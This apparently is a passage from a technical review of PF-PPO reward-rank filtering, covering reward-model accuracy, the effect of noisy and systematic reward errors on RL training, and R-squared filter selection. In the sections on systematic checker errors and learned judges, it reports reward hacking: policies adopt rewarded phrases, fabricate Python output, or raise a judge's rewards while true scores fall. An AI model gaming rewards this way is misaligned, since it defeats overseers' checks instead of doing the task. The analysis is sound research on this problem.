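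Long mathematical answers are harder for reward models to score. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers, which output a number as PF-PPO's reward model does, and generative judges, which write out their verdict. Most classifiers preferred the correct mathematical solution only about 70% of the time. One 70-billion-parameter classifier scored 69.2% on mathematics and 83.1% on writing.

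Those two percentages come from different tests. In mathematics the classifier compared two responses, but in writing it had to rank the best response above three others. It did so 83.1% of the time, which means it got between 83% and 94% of the individual comparisons right, at least 14 points more than in mathematics. But Huang and colleagues kept only writing examples with a clear winner, which made the writing test easier. The mathematical solutions were also about twice as long, at roughly 6,000 tokens, so the gap could come from the subject, the length or the selection of examples.

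Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a generative judge, scored 90.2% on the same mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to the judge's reasoning before it gives a verdict, which a classifier cannot do. How hard it is to score long reasoning therefore depends partly on the type of reward model, and PF-PPO's code experiments used a classifier, the weaker type for this task.

### Does length itself hurt?

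Huang and colleagues tested the effect of answer length separately. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each and matching harmless ones into another, and checked which copy each reward model preferred. A Skywork classifier was about as accurate on long answers as on short ones, and was most accurate when the errors were near the end. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, became less accurate as answers grew longer, and was least accurate when the errors were in the middle.

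The test by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that length alone does not necessarily make a classifier fail. But they inserted one statement per 1,000 tokens, so the classifier had eight chances to notice something wrong in the longest answers. They also left out mathematics, because an inserted error would break the argument. The test does not show whether a classifier can detect a single misplaced index in a long program.

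For long reasoning, results depend on which kind of model does the scoring. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that language models acting as critics got markedly worse as the reasoning got longer, while reward models that score each step stayed steady. Even so, one of these reward models had an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of only 22% on calculation errors, and it did much worse on the other common types.

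*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the steps of agents that use tools. All the models did worse on the longest quarter of trajectories. Their accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. A version of Gemini that reasoned before judging stayed relatively stable. Long trajectories probably also come from harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

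A response can also be too long to fit in the reward model's context window. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Shum and colleagues' reward model could score only 12.5% of agent trajectories, and using it to choose among 32 attempts solved 67.4% of tasks. A limit of 256,000 tokens let it score every trajectory and raised the result to 74.4%.

Length clearly hurts both reward models whose input limit is too short and general language models used as critics. For classifiers like PF-PPO's, the one direct test showed little effect. A better test for PF-PPO would lengthen working programs while keeping exactly one bug in each faulty copy.

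### Scoring each step

A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores every prefix of a response. A reward model that scores only the finished response is an outcome reward model. In the notation of *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a step-level reward model estimates the probability that the first $t$ steps contain an error:

$$f(q, s_1, \dots, s_t) \approx y_t, \qquad y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of the steps } s_1,\dots,s_t \text{ is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

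If the third of five steps is wrong, the correct labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so labeling the steps means finding the first error. Training can then discourage the faulty step without discouraging the two correct ones before it.

In code, it can be unclear where the first error is. The early-bracket program and the correct clear program both store the decimal point in the list. This is harmless until a later line in the early-bracket program inserts the parenthesis without adding 1 to the index. A step-level reward model, like an outcome reward model, must connect the two lines to detect the bug.

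Existing step-level reward models often fail to identify the step where an error occurs. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM tended to report errors later than they occurred, while MathShepherd tended to raise false alarms early on. Some models favoured high scores overall and others low ones. A case study in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows that a step-level reward model can keep giving high scores after a fatal error if it was trained to rank steps without tying them firmly to the final result.

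Rewarding steps alone can also change what the policy learns. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on rewards for its steps, its final answers, or both. With step rewards alone, the model often wrote long chains of plausible steps that contradicted one another. Outcome rewards alone led to more derivation and arithmetic errors, and combining the two produced the fewest catastrophic errors. The analysis of reasoning quality covered only this small model on 45 school-level problems, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

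Most of this work concerns mathematics. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) surveyed code reward models with downloadable weights in September 2026. Most scored only finished programs, and no step-level model met all the study's requirements. The study's Python experiments instead used a step-level reward model for mathematics, and accuracy fell when that model guided the choice of programs.

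## How much harm wrong rewards do to training

The second premise of the argument for filtering is that unreliable rewards harm the update. Whether this is true depends on how far errors cancel out over many responses. Most of the evidence comes from training on verifiable rewards, because researchers can deliberately corrupt a correct check and compare the results.

### When an error reverses an update

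Write each reward as the actual score plus an error, $r_i = s_i + e_i$. Subtracting the group's mean reward then gives

$$A_i = (s_i - \bar{s}) + (e_i - \bar{e})$$

The first bracket is the advantage the response should have, and the second is the error in that advantage. An error that is the same for every response in the group cancels out. The advantage changes sign only when the second bracket is larger in magnitude than the first and has the opposite sign.

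The four functions from the earlier example show both outcomes if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0 on the reward scale.

| Response | Correct advantage | Error | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set, then sort | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Plain sort | −0.5 | +0.9 | **+0.4** |
| Two loops | +0.5 | −0.8 | **−0.3** |
| Crash | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The errors for "set, then sort" and the crash change only the size of the update. The errors for the plain sort and the two loops are larger than 0.5, so both advantages have the wrong sign. Even so, the two working functions have an average advantage of +0.2 and the two broken ones −0.2, so the group's overall effect is still to favour working code, at less than half the proper strength. That would be enough for the policy to improve if the errors fell on different responses in the next group.

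### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword. Two checkers with the same error rates can differ in whether their errors are random or systematic.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 500 are correct. A checker accepts 80% of the correct programs (400) and 30% of the wrong ones (150), so the average reward is 0.55.

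If the errors are random, every wrong program has the same 30% chance of acceptance. Correct programs have an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.55 = +0.25 and wrong ones 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25, compared with ±0.5 under a perfect checker. The average update points in the right direction at half strength, but individual rewards vary about as much as before. Averaging over four times as many responses halves that variation, so training needs about that many more for an equally clear update. Some wrong programs are reinforced, but the next program with the same bug will probably be rejected.

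Now suppose the 150 accepted wrong programs are all neat and share the same bug, and the 100 rejected correct programs are all written in a compact style. The error rates are unchanged, but every time the policy writes a neat, buggy program, that program gets an advantage of +0.45, the same as an ordinary working program. Training eliminates the programs the checker rejects, including the correct ones in the compact style. If the accepted correct and buggy programs keep their proportions, 400 of every 550 programs the policy writes end up correct, or 73%. The checker then accepts everything the policy writes, so the rewards no longer differ and learning stops.

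### A theory of random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO. Their central quantity is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

$$J = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})$$

The checker in the example has J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of wrong responses, $p$, then changes at the rate

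$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong responses die out. With J at zero the policy drifts, and with J below zero wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": noise changes how fast training gets to its end point, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

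They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The table shows the share of held-out problems the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
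| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction at J = 0, as predicted. But training stopped after two passes over the data, so the experiment does not show that noisy runs would eventually catch up with clean ones.

The two runs with J = 0.3 also ended at different levels, which the theory can explain. If 13% of responses are correct, wrong responses outnumber correct ones by almost seven to one, so accepting 70% of the wrong ones adds a lot of noise to the rewards. The advantage gap J/σ is then 0.68, compared with 1.56 if the checker makes only false rejections. The two values are reversed on problems that the policy solves 87% of the time. False acceptances therefore do more harm than false rejections on hard problems and less on easy ones.

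"Rate, not fate" also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference policy, and noise weakens only the pull of the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the resulting accuracy is strictly lower than with clean rewards. How much lower depends on the penalty. For a reference policy that is right 20% of the time and a strong penalty (β = 1), their formula gives a final accuracy of 68% with perfect rewards and 40% with the checker from the example. With β = 0.1, both figures are above 99.9%. The formula assumes that each training step solves the penalised objective exactly, which real training does not do.

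### Training on flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and, with a fixed probability for each question, inverted the rewards of all its responses. With 40% of questions inverted, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

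Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in code. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, where the reward is the share of unit tests passed, and inverted the results for whole groups of responses. The average score late in training was within one percentage point of the clean run when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and 2.0 points lower at 30%. It dropped substantially from 40%. With only 90 validation problems, the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one. Some of the improvement during training may also have come from learning to finish with a block of code, because they added no noise to the penalty for omitting one.

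Inverting the rewards of a whole group is a mild form of corruption. It changes each reward $r$ to $1 - r$, which reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected advantage is $(1-2q)A$, so the order of the responses stays the same on average. Plesner and colleagues measured a peak reward of 0.900 with clean training, 0.891 when they inverted 10% of groups, and 0.864 when they inverted the results of a random 10% of individual responses. The last figure comes from only two runs, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same ordering.

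In a group of eight correct responses, inverting one reward can do more damage than inverting all eight. Inverting all eight leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. Inverting one gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small here. If each response has a 10% chance of inversion, 57% of such groups contain at least one error. These updates cancel over many groups, but they add a lot of noise where a correct checker would have added none. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors in individual responses to have little effect. Individual errors are the relevant case for a reward model, which rarely ranks an entire group backwards.

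### How much the model knew already

Lv and colleagues' result also depends on the policy. In another experiment, they ignored the answers and rewarded the use of 40 stock reasoning phrases, such as "we know that". Qwen's accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before its responses grew so long that they began to exceed the length limit. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

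*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that training brings out a way of reasoning the model already had. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses in which Qwen reasoned through code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and that Qwen is more accurate when it reasons this way. Another explanation is that Qwen had memorized some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

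The cause is still in dispute, but under either explanation, a small drop in MATH-500 scores is weak evidence that a Qwen model can learn from noisy rewards. This affects most of the research, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

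### Wrong answers that the model already prefers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that training is robust to noise. They object that the experiment with 40% inverted rewards used random errors, while the errors of real checkers are not random. If an answer key has a wrong entry, the checker rejects the same correct answer every time and accepts the same wrong one.

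Zhu and Kang also re-examined the data behind a separate claim, that a model trained only on wrong answer keys does almost as well as one trained on correct keys. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was lower than after training on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

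The same model had given these wrong keys as answers before training, so the policy produced them easily and earned about two and a half times as much reward as with correct keys. Its responses became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, the policy solved fewer than the untrained model did.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found that 62% needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

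The theory of random errors does not fit these results well. If every key is wrong, the checker never accepts a correct answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. J is then negative, so the theory predicts that accuracy will collapse, but the model only fell back to the level reached by training on format. This is probably because the errors in the keys share no pattern. The policy can learn the wrong answer to a particular problem, but it learns no general rule for getting new problems wrong, while the habit of boxing an answer carries over to every problem.

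Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by the type of error. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues used random flips that reversed whole groups, while Zhu and Kang used repeated errors that the model already tended to make. The length of training and the KL penalty also matter. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, with a penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from leaving out PPO's clipping, since restoring it raised one noisy result by about 6 points.

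### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A reward error tied to a general feature of responses can do far more damage than a wrong answer key, because the policy can reproduce that feature on any problem. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of decimal numbers by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with each kind of error. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model got right.

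| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

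Random errors lowered Qwen's results by a few points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. Systematic rejections did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic acceptances were much worse. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. But soon almost every response earned the full reward, right or wrong, so the models had nothing left to learn from. Rewarding the word "python" taught models to answer by writing Python-like code and making up its output, which is a bad way to do arithmetic.

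Egashira and colleagues predict which phrases cause a collapse by calculating each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would have under the perfect checker. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are right more often than others. They trained 51 versions of OLMo, each with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of these versions show the pattern.

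| Accepted phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding a common phrase that appears with wrong answers leads to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase that appears with wrong answers tends to disappear, because correct answers earn the same reward and spread faster. Rewarded phrases that appear with correct answers spread along with them, and accuracy then stalls.

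The error rate at the start of training predicts little about how much harm wrong rewards do. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and changed it to accept errors in only one of those directions. The new checker made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because its rewards pushed them consistently in one direction.

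The harm also depends on how much reward the bad habit earns compared with a correct answer. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, training was almost as good as with a perfect checker. A made-up answer then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct one still earned 1, so solving the problem remained the better strategy.

### From noisy checkers to reward models

A reward model gives the same response the same reward every time, and similar responses usually get similar rewards, so its errors repeat, unlike random ones. If it overrates neat code with a certain bug, sampling more such code will not average the error away. The experiments with random flips show how much harm random errors do, but they are a poor guide to the harm from a consistent bias.

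Whether a reward model's bias toward a feature is harmful depends on how often the policy produces that feature and whether the feature goes with correct answers. For example, neat code may well be correct more often than messy code. If so, a reward model that overrates neat code would stall the policy's progress more often than reverse it.

Some biases have little effect because the policy cannot exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP's original tests, which accept some wrong programs. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

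Learned judges have done worse in other experiments. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the test results, Qwen3 8B's actual score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 for real tests. They did one training run with each judge. Gupta and Joshi report that a small policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a step-level reward model scored whole answers.

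Lv and colleagues varied the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by training it for longer or shorter periods. They used three versions to train Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions, then had GPT-4o compare the trained policies' answers to 200 of them. The policy trained with the 85%-accurate version had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy trained with the 75% version, but 25 points above it against the one trained with the 65% version. The least accurate version also gave rewards with about a third of the variance, which can slow training by itself, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

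Part of a reward model's error seems to behave like random noise. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated how often existing reward models wrongly accepted or rejected answers, then corrected the rewards as if these errors were random. Accuracy improved by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. However, Zhu and Kang applied a similar correction to wrong answer keys and found no consistent improvement, even though they supplied the true error rates.

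Reward models also give graded scores instead of a pass or a fail, so both the size and the direction of an error matter. In the example with four functions, one of the two working functions and one of the two broken ones have positive advantages. If only the signs counted, J would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The rewards still favour working code because the two advantages with the wrong sign, +0.4 and −0.3, are the smallest and make up about a third of the total in absolute value.

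This limits the benefit of deleting responses with moderate rewards. Their advantages often have the wrong sign, because a small error can reverse them, but they also change the policy least, and an error at the top of the ranking changes it most. If the plain sort had scored 1.2 and "set, then sort" 0.9, deleting the two middle responses would have removed both working functions and left the buggy one as the only response to reinforce.

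## How filtering by reward rank works

PF-PPO changes which responses are used in the PPO update, but not the update itself. It ranks the responses to each prompt by reward, then samples from them with a fixed probability for each rank. Different probabilities give different filters, and Zhang and Shen propose a way to choose a filter before training starts.

### Sampling, ranking and drawing

One round of training has four steps.

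1. The policy writes N responses to a prompt. Zhang and Shen use N = 5.
2. The reward model scores all N responses, and the algorithm sorts them from highest reward to lowest.
3. A random draw selects a response by its rank. Rank $i$ has probability $w_i$, and the N probabilities sum to 1.
4. The selected responses go into a buffer, and PPO trains the policy and the critic on them as usual.

The list of probabilities is called the weight vector. Zhang and Shen define three:

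$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{BoN}} = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$$

$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{BR}} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2(N-1)}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{2(N-1)}\Big)$$

$$\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{BW}} = \big(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \dots, 0, \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The best-of-N filter (BoN) always takes the top response. The best-random filter (BR) takes the top response half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. The best-worst filter (BW) takes the top or the bottom response with equal probability. With five responses ranked from highest to lowest reward, the selection probabilities are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for BoN, (1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8) for BR and (1/2, 0, 0, 0, 1/2) for BW. Unfiltered PPO with several responses per prompt (PPO-M) would correspond to (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5).

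Of the four Python functions in the first example, BW would select only "set, then sort" and the function that crashes. BR would select "set, then sort" half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time, so training would still sometimes use the buggy plain sort.

BR and BW train on two of the five responses on average. Keeping each response with probability twice its weight would produce this average. BW would then always keep the top and bottom responses, while BR would always keep the top one and keep each of the other four a quarter of the time. The policy must still generate all five responses, and the reward model must score them. Filtering saves computation in the update, where the policy and critic process an average of two responses per prompt instead of five.

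A response's rank depends on the other responses in its group. If five rewards are 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, all are moderate, but BW keeps the first and the last. If all five programs are correct, BW still trains on the lowest-ranked one. The plots that motivate PF-PPO concern the reward itself, so they only loosely support filtering by rank.

A standard result shows how loosely. Kschischang (2019), in *Order Statistics*, derives the distribution of the largest and smallest of $n$ independent samples. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible responses to a prompt that have a lower reward than a given response. With N = 5 and no ties, each filter multiplies the frequency of that response by

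$$\mathrm{BoN}: 5u^4 \qquad \mathrm{BR}: \tfrac{5}{2}u^4 + \tfrac{5}{8}(1-u^4) \qquad \mathrm{BW}: \tfrac{5}{2}\big(u^4 + (1-u)^4\big)$$

| Share of responses with a lower reward | BoN | BR | BW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 1.58 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

BW therefore reduces how often the median response appears in training by about two-thirds, while BR reduces it by only about a quarter. Some median responses remain under BW because they sometimes rank first or last in a group of five.

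### Treating filtered responses as the policy's own

The responses in the buffer no longer follow the policy's own distribution. Zhang and Shen describe them as samples from a filtered policy μ, which consists of the original policy π followed by the ranking and the draw. The objective they would like to maximise is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

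PPO needs the probability of each token and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The original policy provides both, but the filtered policy does not, because whether a response survives depends on its reward, which is known only once the response is complete, and on the other four responses. Even calculating the probability of a whole response under BoN, which is $5u^4$ times its probability under π, requires estimating $u$. This would take many more samples, and $u$ changes whenever the policy does.

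Zhang and Shen make two substitutions. They compute the KL penalty with the probabilities of π instead of μ, and they use the gradient of π in place of the gradient of μ:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

They call the second substitution a straight-through estimator. The name comes from neural networks that contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding a number to 0 or 1. The network rounds the number when it computes its output, but training computes the gradient as if the number had passed straight through unchanged. In PF-PPO, the ranking and the draw decide which responses enter the buffer, and the update then treats each one as an ordinary sample from the policy.

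For example, PPO's probability ratio starts at 1 for every selected response, even if BoN selects it five times as often as the policy produces it. The usual correction for this mismatch divides each response's contribution by the factor in the table above. For BR and BW, that would restore the unfiltered average and cancel the filter's effect, so the method depends on leaving the mismatch uncorrected.

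Zhang and Shen tracked the rewards of the policy's unfiltered responses during training with this approximation. They found that rewards rose at least as high with PF-PPO as with unfiltered PPO, whether the latter used one response per prompt (PPO-S) or several (PPO-M), and concluded that the approximation does not harm reward optimisation. Their result does not show how closely the algorithm follows the filtered objective, because a policy trained on a somewhat different objective could also earn high rewards.

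### Thresholds and powers

Zhang and Shen tested three other filters, which use reward thresholds instead of ranks. PPO-top keeps only responses with rewards above a threshold, PPO-top-random also keeps random responses with 50% probability, and PPO-top-bottom also keeps responses below a second, lower threshold. These correspond to BoN, BR and BW, respectively. Zhang and Shen tuned the thresholds coarsely on separate validation data.

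A threshold can exclude a moderate reward even when it is the highest of the five for its prompt, so it fits the evidence from the plots better than ranking does. But it changes how much each prompt contributes. If PPO-top-bottom used thresholds instead of ranks, an easy problem might supply five good examples and no bad ones, a hard problem only bad ones, and a problem of medium difficulty nothing.

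Zhang and Shen also tested a gradual version, PPO-pow-k, which makes the probability of drawing a response proportional to a power of its absolute reward:

$$w(x,y) \propto |r(x,y)|^k$$

Their reward model gives rewards between −1 and 1, so moderate rewards are those near zero. The table uses invented rewards for five responses and shows the percentage of draws that would go to each.

| Reward | BoN | BR | BW | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
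|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 12.5 × 4 = 50 | 50 | 35 | 45 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

As k rises, the power filter becomes more like BW, but unlike BW, it depends on where the zero point lies. Subtracting 0.2 from all five rewards changes neither their ranks nor any predicted preference, but with k = 2, the share of draws going to the best response falls from 45% to 27%, and the share going to the worst rises from 36% to 54%. Zhang and Shen suggest that rank-based filters may have worked better than the others because they are less sensitive to how a particular reward model distributes its rewards.

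Implementation details can also change what a filter does. verl, a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning, includes a PF-PPO function with three options: power weights (the default, with k = 2), best-worst and best-random. The function compares all the responses it receives, without separating them by prompt. If a developer passed it 1,024 responses to many prompts, and no two responses had the same reward, the best-worst option would fill the new batch with copies of two responses.

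The best-random option gives the top response a weight of 0.4 and every other response 0.1. With five responses, these weights match BR exactly, but with 1,024, the top response gets only 0.4% of the draws. The function draws with replacement until the batch reaches its original size, so it does not reduce the computation needed for the update. With pass/fail rewards, every response ties for the highest or the lowest, so the best-worst option excludes nothing.

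### Choosing a filter by R-squared

Zhang and Shen choose the weight vector by measuring how well rewards predict actual scores among the responses that each filter selects. They apply a filter to a policy's responses, group the selected ones by reward as in the earlier plots, and fit a straight line through the resulting points. If $\bar{s}_g$ is the average actual score of group $g$, $\hat{s}_g$ the score that the line predicts for it, and $\bar{s}$ the mean over all groups, then

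$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (\bar{s}_g - \hat{s}_g)^2}{\sum_g (\bar{s}_g - \bar{s})^2}$$

R-squared is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the mean. Zhang and Shen measured it for policies from three stages of an ordinary RLHF run.

| Policy | No filter | BoN | BR | BW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| Midway through RLHF | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.935 | 0.956 |
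| End of RLHF | 0.876 | 0.431 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

Zhang and Shen interpret these figures as showing that BR and BW make the reward model more accurate on the selected responses, while BoN does not. The filters rank in the same order at all three stages, so testing the supervised policy alone would have revealed the ranking. That policy exists before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer can compare many filters by sampling and scoring some responses, without running PPO for each filter. They recommend repeating the measurement for each new task and reward model, since the best filter may differ.

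The measurement requires actual scores. On a task without tests, people would have to grade a sample of responses, and R-squared would then also reflect the graders' disagreements.

### R-squared when every reward is equally reliable

A higher R-squared need not mean that the selected rewards are more reliable. The following model, which is not Zhang and Shen's, shows why. Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each actual score is the reward plus random noise that also has variance 1:

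$$s = r + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e) = 1$$

The noise is the same at high, moderate and low rewards, so the first premise of the argument for filtering is false in this model. A filter selects responses by reward alone, so the noise among the selected responses still has variance 1. Only the variance of the selected rewards changes. If that variance is V, then

$$R^2 = \frac{V}{V+1}$$

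Without a filter, V is 1 and R-squared is 0.50. With a filter, V follows from the expected ranks of five samples. According to Kschischang, the largest of five standard normal samples has a mean of about 1.16 and the smallest a mean of about −1.16, both with a variance of 0.448.

BoN selects only the largest, so V = 0.448 and R-squared is 0.448/1.448, or 0.31.

BW selects the largest half the time and the smallest half the time. The mean is zero, and V is the variance within each half plus the squared distance of each half from the mean:

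$$V_{\mathrm{BW}} = 0.448 + 1.163^2 = 1.80, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1.80}{2.80} = 0.64$$

For BR, it is easiest to start with the average squared reward. The top response has an average square of 1.80. The squares of all five responses add up to 5 on average, which leaves 3.20 for the other four. BR gives the top response a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/8, so the average square is 1.80/2 + 3.20/8 = 1.30. The mean reward is 1.163/2 − 1.163/8 = 0.436, because the other four average values add up to −1.163. Subtracting the squared mean gives

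$$V_{\mathrm{BR}} = 1.30 - 0.436^2 = 1.11, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1.11}{2.11} = 0.53$$

From lowest to highest, the order is BoN, no filter, BR and BW, the same order that Zhang and Shen measured. A developer who applied their rule would choose BW, even though all rewards in the model are equally reliable.

BW could raise R-squared even if it favoured responses with less reliable rewards. If the noise variance among its selected responses were 1.5 instead of 1, R-squared would be 1.80/3.30, or 0.55, which is still higher than without a filter. BW would lose this advantage only if its noise variance were at least 80% greater than average.

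Sampling more responses also raises R-squared without improving any reward. According to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*, the highest and lowest of ten samples average 1.54 and −1.54. V is then at least 1.54², or 2.37, which puts R-squared for BW above 0.70. With thirty samples, R-squared would be above 0.80.

The same logic applies to the power filters, which draw samples in proportion to $|r|^k$. With normal rewards, V equals k + 1, so R-squared is 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Zhang and Shen's values also rise with k, from 0.926 to 0.939 and 0.946. However, the model puts all three filters above BW, while Zhang and Shen measured slightly lower values for them than for BW. Bounded rewards limit how far a power filter can increase the spread, but even with rewards distributed evenly between −1 and 1, the model would put k = 2 and k = 3 above BW. The model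 therefore explains the order of the three main filters better than it explains how the power filters compare with BW.

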